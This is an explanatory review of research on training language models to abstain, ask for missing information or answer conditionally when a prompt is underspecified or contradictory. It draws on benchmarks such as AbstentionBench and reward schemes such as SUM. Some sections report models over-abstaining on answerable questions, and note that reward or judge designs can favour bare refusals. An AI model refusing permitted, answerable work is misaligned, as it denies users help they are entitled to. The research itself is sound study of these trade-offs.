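# Training language models to abstain or hypothesise under missing or contradictory context

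## Prompts that do not determine an answer, and the ways to respond

Much of a language model's training rewards it for producing answers, but many prompts do not determine an answer. A user may leave out a number, write "recently" where the date matters, or paste in two documents that disagree. The model can still produce a fluent reply by making up whatever is missing, and someone who sees only the reply is unlikely to notice. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to say that no answer follows, ask for the missing fact, or give an answer that states how it depends on the unknown.

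People often leave information out of a prompt because they do not yet know what matters. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a model that runs its own searches and writes a long report with citations. It compares each first query with the same person's final query, written after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample is small, and the pairs come only from conversations in which somebody rephrased a query, so the figures describe what people omit but cannot be used to estimate how often they omit it.

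### Counting the answers

School mathematics gives cleaner cases. A problem in AoPS's *2002 AMC 8* (2022), a copy of an American contest paper, describes a ten-problem contest in which a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answered every problem and scored 29, and the task is to find how many she got right. If the number is n, then 5n − 2(10 − n) = 29, so 7n = 49 and n = 7.

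Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, removed the scoring rule. In their version right answers add points and wrong answers subtract points, and the prompt gives no amounts. Write p for the points gained and q for the points lost. Then pn − q(10 − n) = 29, which gives

n = (29 + 10q) / (p + q).

With point values of 5 and 2, Olivia got seven right, as before, and with 4 and 7 she got nine. The prompt still narrows the answer. If the points are whole numbers, she got 1, 3, 7 or 9 right, because an even number of right answers would make the total even, five would make it a multiple of five, and the total is neither.

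In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this view into a definition. A question is answerable if the quantity it asks about has the same value in every state of affairs that fits the given information. If several values remain, the prompt is underspecified. If no state of affairs fits, the prompt is contradictory, as it would be if Olivia had scored 30 under the original rule. Contradiction needs a separate clause because, when no states fit, it is trivially true that they all agree, so the question would otherwise count as answerable.

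Some papers do not distinguish problems with several valid answers from problems with none. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as having a missing premise if the full set of premises yields exactly one valid answer and the set with one premise removed yields any other number, including zero. *RePro* (2026), a work on rewriting benchmark problems, separates the two cases. It calls a problem ill-defined if information is missing or ambiguous, and infeasible if its conditions conflict so that no valid solution exists. The distinction matters in practice because fixing an underspecified prompt requires another fact, while fixing a contradictory one requires withdrawing or correcting a fact already there.

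Ambiguous prompts are a borderline case. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) reserves "underspecified" for problems that have a clear reading but lack a value, such as "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" An ambiguous prompt has several readings, each with its own answer. The effect on the user is much the same, and "underspecified" here covers vague facts as well as missing ones.

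The other is a request with many good answers, such as *Name an animal that lives in the desert*, an example from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). Nothing is missing from this prompt, and a camel and a lizard are both correct answers. A prompt is underspecified when its possible answers exclude one another, as seven and nine do for Olivia.

### When the gap is in the model

A question can also have exactly one answer that the model never learned, such as the birthplace of an obscure official. The prompt is already complete, so asking the user for more information would be pointless, and the useful next step is to search. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call the two situations data uncertainty (the question lacks a unique answer) and model uncertainty (the answer exists but the model can't supply it). They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and had each model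 either answer or output one of two labels to identify the kind of uncertainty that prevented it from answering.

Models often confused flawed questions with questions beyond their own ability. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8% at recognising flawed questions and 4.0% at recognising its own limits, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On mathematical problems, a much larger model in the same family scored 84.8% at recognising its limits when it answered directly, but the version that reasons at length first scored 0.0%. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning builds in an expectation that a solution must exist, so a model that fails to find one labels the question as flawed. If so, models sometimes respond "the problem does not give enough information" because they failed to solve the problem, and a test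 made up only of unanswerable questions would count that response as a success.

### Five responses to the incomplete contest

Tong and colleagues sort replies to a prompt with a missing premise into five kinds. In plainer names than theirs, and applied to Olivia's contest, they look like this:

| Response | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Fabricated premise | Olivia answered seven problems correctly. |
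| Stated assumption | Assuming 5 points for a right answer and 2 off for a wrong one, seven. |
| Abstention | The number cannot be determined, because the problem does not give the points. |
| Conditional answer | (29 + 10q)/(p + q), for p points gained and q lost: seven for 5 and 2, nine for 4 and 7. |
| Clarifying question | How many points does a right answer earn, and how many does a wrong one lose? |

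Papers define abstention differently, which makes their results harder to compare. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large test of unanswerable questions, count both requests for clarification and replies that set out several perspectives as abstention. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) also counts requests for clarification. An "abstention rate" from such a source may therefore combine responses from three rows of the table.

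The fabricated premise gives the user a definite number and no reason to doubt it. If the invented rule happens to match the real one, the number is right by luck. (A model that saw the 2002 problem in its training text might well answer seven.) It is hard to think of a case where this serves the user better than a stated assumption, which takes one extra clause. In longer work the invention is also harder to catch. Wen, Dong and colleagues removed details from the queries of three existing benchmarks and gave the edited queries to three research agents. The reports met noticeably fewer of the original requirements. The agents had filled the gaps from habits acquired in training, mostly without asking. Where the researchers could check citations, the sources supported the claims about as well as before, so a report can have sound citations throughout and still not answer the user's question.

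When a model answers and states its assumption, the user can use the answer at once and correct the assumption if it is wrong. This is the best choice when one guess is much more likely than the rest and a mistake does little harm. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a similar rule that OpenAI has for its own models. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and a trivial question may be better as an assumption that the user can correct. By default, the model should attempt the task and mention what further information would help. The rule changes when mistakes are hard to undo. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and loses all the files on it.

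Tong and colleagues appear to disagree with this default. They penalise a stated assumption, though less heavily than a silent one, and rank all three remaining responses above it. Much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. In a contest with unknown points, no guess is clearly better than the others, so "assuming 5 and 2" is close to arbitrary. Someone who asks for a restaurant "near the station" in a town with one station hardly needs to say which station they mean. A training set built from broken mathematics problems contains many cases like Olivia's and few like the restaurant request, so a model trained on it could learn to avoid reasonable assumptions as well as arbitrary ones.

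Abstaining without giving a reason protects the user from a false answer but does little else. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes flawed problems that call for a "diagnostic refusal", which states that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a short explanation. A refusal that does not engage with the mathematics counts as wrong. Abstention is the right choice when nobody can answer a clarifying question and too much information is missing for a formula to be informative, as with a geometry problem whose figure is missing.

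A conditional answer lets a user who has the contest rules work out the result without a second exchange. The formula also shows how much the missing fact matters, which a question alone does not. This works well with two unknown numbers, but when there are many possibilities and no common formula, the reply becomes a long list. People face the same choice in conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes a customer who asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, name a few likely drinks, or ask what the customer wants. The experiment varied the number of options and how predictable the customer's taste was. When the list was long, participants named only the matching drinks more often if the customer's taste was predictable than if it was uncertain.

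### When a question is worth asking

Of the five responses, only a clarifying question can bring the missing fact into the conversation, and Tong and colleagues rank it highest for that reason. The question has to ask for the right facts, and Li and colleagues look for the smallest set that would settle the answer. For Janet's eggs, that is one fact, the number she started with. For Olivia's scoring rule, it is two, although one is sometimes enough. If the user says only that a right answer earns 4 points, and points are whole numbers, nine is the only possibility, but a reply of 5 leaves both seven and nine. Huang and colleagues allow for this in their test by defining the number of missing facts as the number needed in the worst case.

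*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a model estimate how much the user's reply would improve its action, subtract a penalty for the exchange, and ask only if the result is positive.

Olivia's contest can serve as a toy model of when to ask. Suppose the two scoring rules, 5 and 2 or 4 and 7, are equally likely, a correct final answer is worth 1, and asking the user a question subtracts c. Guessing is worth 1/2 on average and asking is worth 1 − c, so asking is better whenever c is below 1/2. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and doing so subtracts d, then answering first is worth 1 − d/2, because a correction is needed only half the time. Asking is then better only if c is below d/2, so the model should answer first when c and d are equal. If acting on the wrong guess also causes harm h, the threshold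 rises to (d + h)/2. This harm is close to zero for a wrong sum but enormous for the deleted files.

The calculation only works if the user can see what needs correcting. They can when the model states its assumption but not when it fabricates a premise, which is the best argument for the extra clause.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried the method with simulated users. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking by around six points. When users could correct answers with little effort, the method's estimates often showed no benefit from asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not base their questions on whether asking would help, and they asked fewer the longer they reasoned.

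There is less evidence from real users. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction at 5.3 with an assistant that asked clarifying questions and 4.9 with one that did not. They also reported less need to double-check responses from the assistant that asked questions (5.1 against 5.7), but their trust did not change significantly. These effects are modest, and participants mostly found the questions relevant. The results might well be worse with a series of irrelevant questions.

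### How training changes the response

A developer first trains a language model to continue text from a very large collection, and then trains it further on how to respond. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns this by imitation. A person or another model writes good responses to a set of prompts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it tends to produce similar text. To teach a model to ask for missing information, one could pair the incomplete contest with a request for the scoring rule. The known hazard is over-abstention, which means abstaining on answerable questions. The survey *Know Your Limits* cites two studies in which fine-tuning a model to abstain made it wrongly refuse more often.

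Reinforcement learning needs no written response to copy. The model produces responses, each one gets a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. For ordinary mathematics, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final number with the answer key. Right-or-wrong scoring never makes abstaining better than guessing, because only a guess can earn the point. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) designed a reward to encourage refusals, but refusing an answerable problem still earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A graded reward has more than two levels, so abstaining, asking and answering conditionally can each earn a different score.

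Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Suppose a model produces four responses to the incomplete contest. Three invent a scoring rule, and one asks for it and receives a higher reward. Because asking scores above the group's average, training makes it more likely. If all four invent a rule and receive the same reward, the prompt has no effect, so the model must sometimes produce a behaviour before the reward can strengthen it.

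That may be why it is so useful to start with imitation. Tong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on their Qwen3 models before applying Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a related method. Without the fine-tuning, the model learned more slowly and ended with a lower score.

A program can check whether an answer is seven, but it cannot easily tell a conditional answer from a stated assumption, since both may contain the same formula. Shi and colleagues instruct the model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format, which a program can match exactly, but this method recognises only one kind of response. Another option is to use a second language model, called a judge model, to classify or score the responses. Tong and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort test responses into their five kinds, and human experts agreed with it on about 98% of sampled responses from GPT-5 itself and 95% of those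 from a Qwen model. This is good agreement on the labels, but it does not show whether the labels are ranked correctly. Because the same categories decide both the reward in training and the score on the test, a trained model is bound to score well.

### What the researchers hope to gain

The most common aim is to reduce invented facts. Shi and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning on solvable problems makes models confidently answer unsolvable ones. A plain refusal meets this aim. Tong and colleagues want more useful replies. They accept that refusing is safer than inventing, but consider it often less helpful than naming the missing variable or asking for it. These aims differ, since a model that abstained on every prompt would invent nothing but be useless.

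Fan and colleagues add a third aim, which is to reduce wasted reasoning. They removed a necessary number from grade-school word problems and measured response length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used an average of 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, used about 200 on each kind. When asked only *What is the value of a?*, DeepSeek-R1 produced thousands of tokens and settled on 2. Despite its longer responses, it abstained on only 16.5% of the incomplete word problems, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues report that reasoning models often identified the missing premise early but kept reasoning, rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant.

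## What models do without this training, as measured by AbstentionBench

Fan and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems with a piece missing. *AbstentionBench*, which Polina Kirichenko and three colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, covers a wider range of questions without a definite answer. It combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions, and it mostly tests models as their developers released them. The questions that call for abstention fall into six groups:

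- unknown answers (which country will host the 2050 Olympics?)
- false premises (when did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?)
- facts that may have changed since training (the current audience score of a television series)
- subjective questions (who is the most innovative inventor alive?)
- underspecified context (a counselor advises Betty and James, and the model must say which of them wants to study science)
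- underspecified intent (when did "we" last miss a basketball tournament, with no team named?)

The last two groups are underspecified prompts. The other groups need different remedies, since no fact from the user would settle who hosts the 2050 Olympics. An average over the whole benchmark therefore only roughly measures how models treat missing information.

For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues used an existing set of unanswerable word problems (UMWP) and built three more sets from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (here, mathematics exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). To build these, they deleted everything before the final question in each problem and kept the original as the answerable version. One science item was reduced to "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of places in a cell. The reasoning model s1.1 chose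 "ribosome to the proteasome" and gave an explanation.

### Measuring abstention and over-abstention

The judge model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. It reads each question and reply and outputs "yes" if the reply abstains and "no" otherwise. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, used half of them to tune the judge, and found that it agreed with their labels on 88% of the rest, compared with 89% for GPT-4o.

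The judge's prompt also includes the benchmark's label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. This is odd because a judge that leans towards the label in doubtful cases would make models look better on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. To detect over-abstention, the benchmark uses precision, the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Precision also depends on the proportion of questions that are answerable. A model that abstains on 66 of 100 unanswerable questions and 6 of 100 answerable ones has a recall of 66% and a precision of 66/72, or 92%. With 900 answerable questions, the same behaviour would produce 54 mistaken abstentions, and precision would fall to 66/120, or 55%. The over-abstention rate, the share of answerable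 questions on which the model abstains, would still be 6%. This rate is the better guide to what users would experience, because most of their questions are presumably answerable.

Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so they focused on recall. A later result makes the precision finding less certain. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, ran Llama 3.1 8B on a sample of 2,104 questions from their version of *AbstentionBench*. Recall was 66%, as in the original paper, but precision was only 54%. The original paper plots precision for each dataset, while Inspect Evals gives one overall figure, which may explain part of the difference.

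### Scale, reasoning and prompting

The models in the 2025 paper date from 2024 and early 2025. These are the average scores for six of them, where accuracy refers to answerable questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
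| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model) | 80% | 66% |

The paper's best-known finding is that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. This figure is in percentage points and averages a 28-point fall for s1.1 and a 20-point fall for the DeepSeek model. In relative terms, their recall fell by 39% and 30%. The comparison is a good one because each reasoning model and its counterpart share the same underlying model. The fall also appears on the mathematics and science sets, where reasoning training is supposed to help.

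Both of these models learned to reason by imitating text from other models, so the 24-point drop doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average recall from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. o1 also scored close to GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't said enough about how the two are related for this to be a clean comparison.

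On prompts with underspecified context, Tülu's largest fall came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too few such prompts. If they are right, adding more would be an obvious thing to try.

Making models larger barely improved abstention. Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Longer reasoning did not consistently help either. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on the GSM8K problems and got worse on UMWP. On the science questions, o1 abstained on 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

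Prompting worked better. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a long system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask when a question was unclear. Recall rose for both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision. They doubt that the prompt fixes how models fundamentally reason about uncertainty. Still, a method that trains models to abstain should have to outperform a good prompt, because prompting costs far less.

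### Removing a single number

*AbstentionBench* deletes the whole context from its GSM8K questions, which makes it obvious that information is missing, and o1 abstained on 95% of them. In April 2025, Fan and colleagues removed just one number from GSM8K problems, and o1 abstained on only 56%. The two tests use different judges and different selections of problems, but a gap this large suggests that abstention depends heavily on how a question is made unanswerable.

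Fan and colleagues built four sets of unsolvable math problems. The first contains 50 program-generated formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). For the second, they swapped the final questions of 300 elementary word problems, so that a story about cookies might end by asking about pencils. The third contains 582 GSM8K problems with one number removed, and the fourth contains 58 competition problems with one premise removed. People checked that the altered word problems were unsolvable.

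Models abstained less as the gap became harder to see. GPT-4o abstained on 96% of the swapped questions but only 15% of the competition problems, while DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84% and 4%. Their rates on the incomplete GSM8K problems fell in between. Both models over-abstained on at most 0.5% of the complete GSM8K problems.

Like DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o1 wrote far more when a GSM8K problem was missing a number. o3-mini went from 384 tokens on complete problems to 1,516 on incomplete ones, and o1 went from 348 to 838. Much of the extra text was guesswork. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per incomplete problem, compared with 4 times per complete one. But o1 abstained on 56% of the incomplete problems, the highest rate of the twelve models, so a model that reasons at length does not always invent the missing number.

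Models can also pick up this habit from another model's responses. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. It then wrote longer responses to both complete and incomplete GSM8K problems, and abstained less on the incomplete ones. This is consistent with the large falls in abstention that *AbstentionBench* reports for s1.1 and the DeepSeek model, which were also trained on another model's reasoning.

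### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

A model that fails to abstain may not have detected the problem, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases. They used 1,000 real search queries from the AmbigQA dataset. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because a different actress played her in each of three film versions. Ten models first answered the questions, then in a separate test classified each question as ambiguous or not. Another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether the answers contained a refusal or a clarifying question.

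GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but asked a clarifying question about only 0.5% of them. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 76% and 0.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, about 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it asked them slightly more often about the clear questions (5.4%). No model refused more than 2% of the ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not show it. Their evidence that models do not show it is strong, but their evidence that models recognise it is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o also called 62% of the *clear* questions ambiguous. With clear and ambiguous questions weighted equally, it was right 59% of the time, and the best of the ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise ambiguity is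 a readiness to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility. A model that acted on such judgments would ask many needless questions.

The low rate of asking is also partly due to the first test's instruction to answer. (The judge's labels were not fully consistent either. It found almost no refusals or questions from GPT-4.1, yet classed only 92% of that model's replies as plain answers.) The effect of adding documents is harder to attribute to these problems. When GPT-4o was given Wikipedia passages, it recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions instead of 80% and stopped asking altogether. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the mere presence of supporting text as a sign that the question is answerable.

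### Newer models

Later results show some progress, but they come from different tests and don't form a single trend. *TIAR* (May 2026), a training paper, offers the closest comparison because it tested three models from late 2025 on parts of *AbstentionBench*. GPT-5.2 abstained on 67.9% of the unanswerable UMWP problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained on 62.3%. None of them abstained on an answerable problem. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 53 unanswerable problems, which would put GPT-5.2 three problems ahead of the other two. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 57% on the same dataset in the Inspect Evals run.

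*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) reports scores for the 2025 Qwen3 models on 744 questions from *AbstentionBench* and from the problems of Fan and colleagues. Without special training, Qwen3-8B solved 92% of the answerable questions and abstained on 48% of the unanswerable ones, where its responses averaged 4,625 tokens. Adding two sentences that told it to answer if the question was answerable from the given information, and otherwise to abstain, raised abstention on the unanswerable questions to 79%. Its responses to those questions shortened to an average of 1,563 tokens, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell by two percentage points. The model never abstained on an answerable question, with or without the added instruction.

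Prompting also had a large effect on models that plan actions for robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as "Move that over there" with nothing to show what "that" is. In May 2026 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and the best prompting method raised this to 93.6%. But all 6,069 instructions call for abstention, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

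Agents that use software tools still miss many such cases. *AgentAbstain* (July 2026) tests whether such agents hold back when they should not act. On the lower of its two measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 59.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 53.4% and GPT-5.5 52.5%, compared with 33.0% for the much older GPT-4o.

Some newer models abstain often, though not always on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026), a multiple-choice test, measures how often models abstain when the correct answer is among the options and when it is replaced with a wrong one. With the correct answer present, the rate was 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, about 6% for the Gemini models, 36–49% for the Claude models and 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Some of these abstentions may be justified by a lack of knowledge about Arctic science. More worryingly, replacing the correct answer raised the rate by at most 11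 points, and the change was statistically clear for only two of the eight models. Most of the variation reflects how willing a model is to abstain in general, and little of it reflects whether the correct answer is present.

Models that readily abstain can also do so on answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (March 2026), a test of answering from documents, Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining when the evidence was inadequate, but it also had the highest over-abstention rate, 26%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

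### Does counting abstentions undervalue conditional answers?

The rules for what counts as abstention differ most on replies that fall between a plain answer and a refusal. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), from February 2026, uses a judge prompt close to the one in *AbstentionBench* but adds "making assumptions" to the signs of abstention. For the undefined formulas and swapped questions, Fan and colleagues went the other way and told their judge to treat any number or "formula with variables" as an answer. For Olivia's contest without its scoring rule, the three prompts would probably give these labels:

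| Reply | *AbstentionBench* | Fan and colleagues | *Statistical Early Stopping* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven. | answer | answer | answer |
| Assuming 5 points and 2 off, seven. | unclear | answer | abstention |
| (29 + 10q)/(p + q), with examples | abstention | answer | abstention |
| The points are missing. What are they? | abstention | abstention | abstention |

*AbstentionBench* does not penalise a conditional answer to an underspecified prompt, because its judge counts replies that cover each possibility as abstentions. This makes the main finding more secure, since s1.1 can't have lost 28 points by switching from refusals to conditional answers. The same argument does not apply to DeepSeek-R1's 6% abstention rate on the undefined formulas, where some of the "answers" may have been sensible expressions in a and b.

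AbstentionBench undervalues conditional answers because it scores them the same as "I don't know". Under the judge's instructions, accuracy does not affect the label, so a correct formula for the number of problems Olivia got right, an incorrect formula and a bare refusal all get the same credit. A developer who tuned a model to this score would have no reason to prefer the correct formula, and a refusal is much easier for the model to learn.

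A simple rule makes sense here because a small judge model can apply it fairly reliably. Conditional answers would also be unhelpful for many of the benchmark's questions, such as which city will host the 2050 Olympics. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of counterfactual questions because speculating or hypothesising might be a better response to them than abstaining. That was reasonable for a test of abstention, but it removed some of the cases where a conditional answer would have the clearest advantage. To measure that advantage, a benchmark would have to record which kind of reply the model gave, as Tong and colleagues do, and check that the formula or the listed cases are correct.

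## Mixing unanswerable maths problems into training

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics never rewards abstention. The simplest remedy is to replace some of the answerable problems with unanswerable ones and reward the model for writing "I don't know" on those. Shi and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). Tong and colleagues later used the recipe as a baseline, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains on the same problems.

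### Breaking problems that had answers

Shi and colleagues started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, many of them from mathematics contests. They prompted o3-mini to make each problem unanswerable. The prompt describes five kinds of edit, with an example of each:

- Delete a key fact. Suzanne runs "a race" instead of a five-kilometre race, and her parents donate $10 for the first kilometre and double the amount for each one after that.
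- Make a fact vague. Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
- Add an impossible condition. A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes.
- Ask about something absent. Three named children share 600 marbles, and the question is how many a fourth child has.
- Delete the question. A problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?"

In the original problem, Suzanne's parents owe $310. Without the distance, we can only say that they owe 10(2ⁿ − 1) dollars for a race of n kilometres.

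The prompt also required o3-mini to try solving its own edited problem, and to edit it again if it succeeded. The model had to avoid telltale words such as "unknown" and "missing", and it could decline to edit a problem if there was no natural way to make it unanswerable.

Two of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 300 edits. They judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, which often left the problem solvable or broke it too obviously. They agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Even experts can find it hard to tell whether an edited olympiad problem still has an answer. People verified the 246 problems in the test set, but the training problems were included based on the sample results.

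### What earns the reward

Every problem, answerable or not, ends with an instruction to write "I don't know." in a box if the model does not know the answer. The rewards are as follows:

| Final reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | none exists |
| Any other definite answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional answer or clarifying question | 0 | 0 |

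For Suzanne's race, a model that gives the formula 10(2ⁿ − 1) or asks how long the race is receives no reward, just as if it had made up a distance. The recipe can therefore teach a model to abstain, but not to give these more useful responses.

With these rewards, the proportion of unanswerable problems determines how tempting it is to abstain everywhere. Let u be that proportion and s the share of answerable problems that the model can solve. Always answering earns (1 − u)s on average, and always abstaining earns u. With 10% unanswerable problems, always abstaining is better only for a model that solves fewer than 11% of the answerable ones. With 30%, the threshold is 43%, and with 50% it is 100%. A model that can tell the two kinds of problem apart does better than either policy. Where it can't tell, a larger share of unanswerable problems pushes it towards "I don't know". (The size of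 the reward matters too, and other researchers have varied it.)

### How much abstention came back

Shi and colleagues trained four small open models from 2024 for 200 steps of PPO, which took about 150 GPU-hours for each of the larger models. Training only on answerable problems nearly eliminated abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP's unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Across the four models and three test sets, nine of the twelve abstention rates ended at 2% or lower.

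The headline fall of more than 80% is relative to rates that were often already low. It also looks much worse than the fall of one or two percentage points that *AbstentionBench* found after the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues count only the exact boxed phrase as abstention, so they score a model that writes "the length of the race is not given" as failing to abstain.

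They then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. Each cell in this table shows the percentage after ordinary training, then the percentage after training with the 10% mix.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention: SUM test set | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 1 |
| Abstention: UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
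| Abstention: SelfAware (factual) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
| Accuracy: GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
| Accuracy: AMC 2023 contest | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |
| Accuracy: average of five maths tests | 53 → 50 | 53 → 50 | 34 → 32 | 49 → 47 |

The three larger models changed dramatically and lost an average of two to four points on answerable mathematics. Shi and colleagues call this loss minimal, which is fair for the average but understates the drop on the AMC contest, where the Qwen models lost seven to ten points. That test has only 40 problems, so ten points is four problems, but all four models got worse on it. Scores on a harder set of olympiad problems fell by only one or two points, so difficulty alone does not explain the AMC loss.

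The smallest model barely changed with the 10% mix. At 30%, its average abstention rate jumped from around 15% to 90% while its accuracy held steady. A likely reason is that it almost never wrote "I don't know" at first, so the reward had few such answers to reinforce. Learning speeds fit this explanation. The two instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow instructions like the one about the box, often levelled off within 50 steps, while the plain Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

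Mixing in 1% unanswerable problems had almost no effect on any model. A 50% mix raised abstention to at least 95% in three of the models, including 98% for Llama, but average accuracy fell from 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost hardly any accuracy, so the best proportion depends on the model.

Part of this loss of accuracy may come from training on fewer answerable problems rather than from over-abstention. The unanswerable problems replace answerable ones, so at 50% the model practises on half as many problems that it can solve. Shi and colleagues do not separate the two effects or report how often the trained models abstained on answerable problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a version of the SUM test set with 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, so this rate could be measured.

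### Transfer to problems written by people

The models trained only on problems that o3-mini had edited, so UMWP is a useful check on whether they learned anything more general. In *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024), Sun, Yin and colleagues took word problems from four school-level collections and asked two annotators to make them unanswerable. The researchers kept an edited problem only if three other people all marked it as unanswerable. UMWP contains 2,600 unanswerable problems and 2,600 answerable ones. About half of the unanswerable problems include a vague fact, such as Jack receiving "some emails" in the morning, and about a third are missing a fact.

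The labels are still open to dispute. Five volunteers who attempted 200 of the problems averaged an F1 of 93%, compared with 85% for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues also treat a formula containing variables as a sign that the model has recognised the missing information, so their scoring would credit the formula for Suzanne's race, which earns no reward in SUM training.

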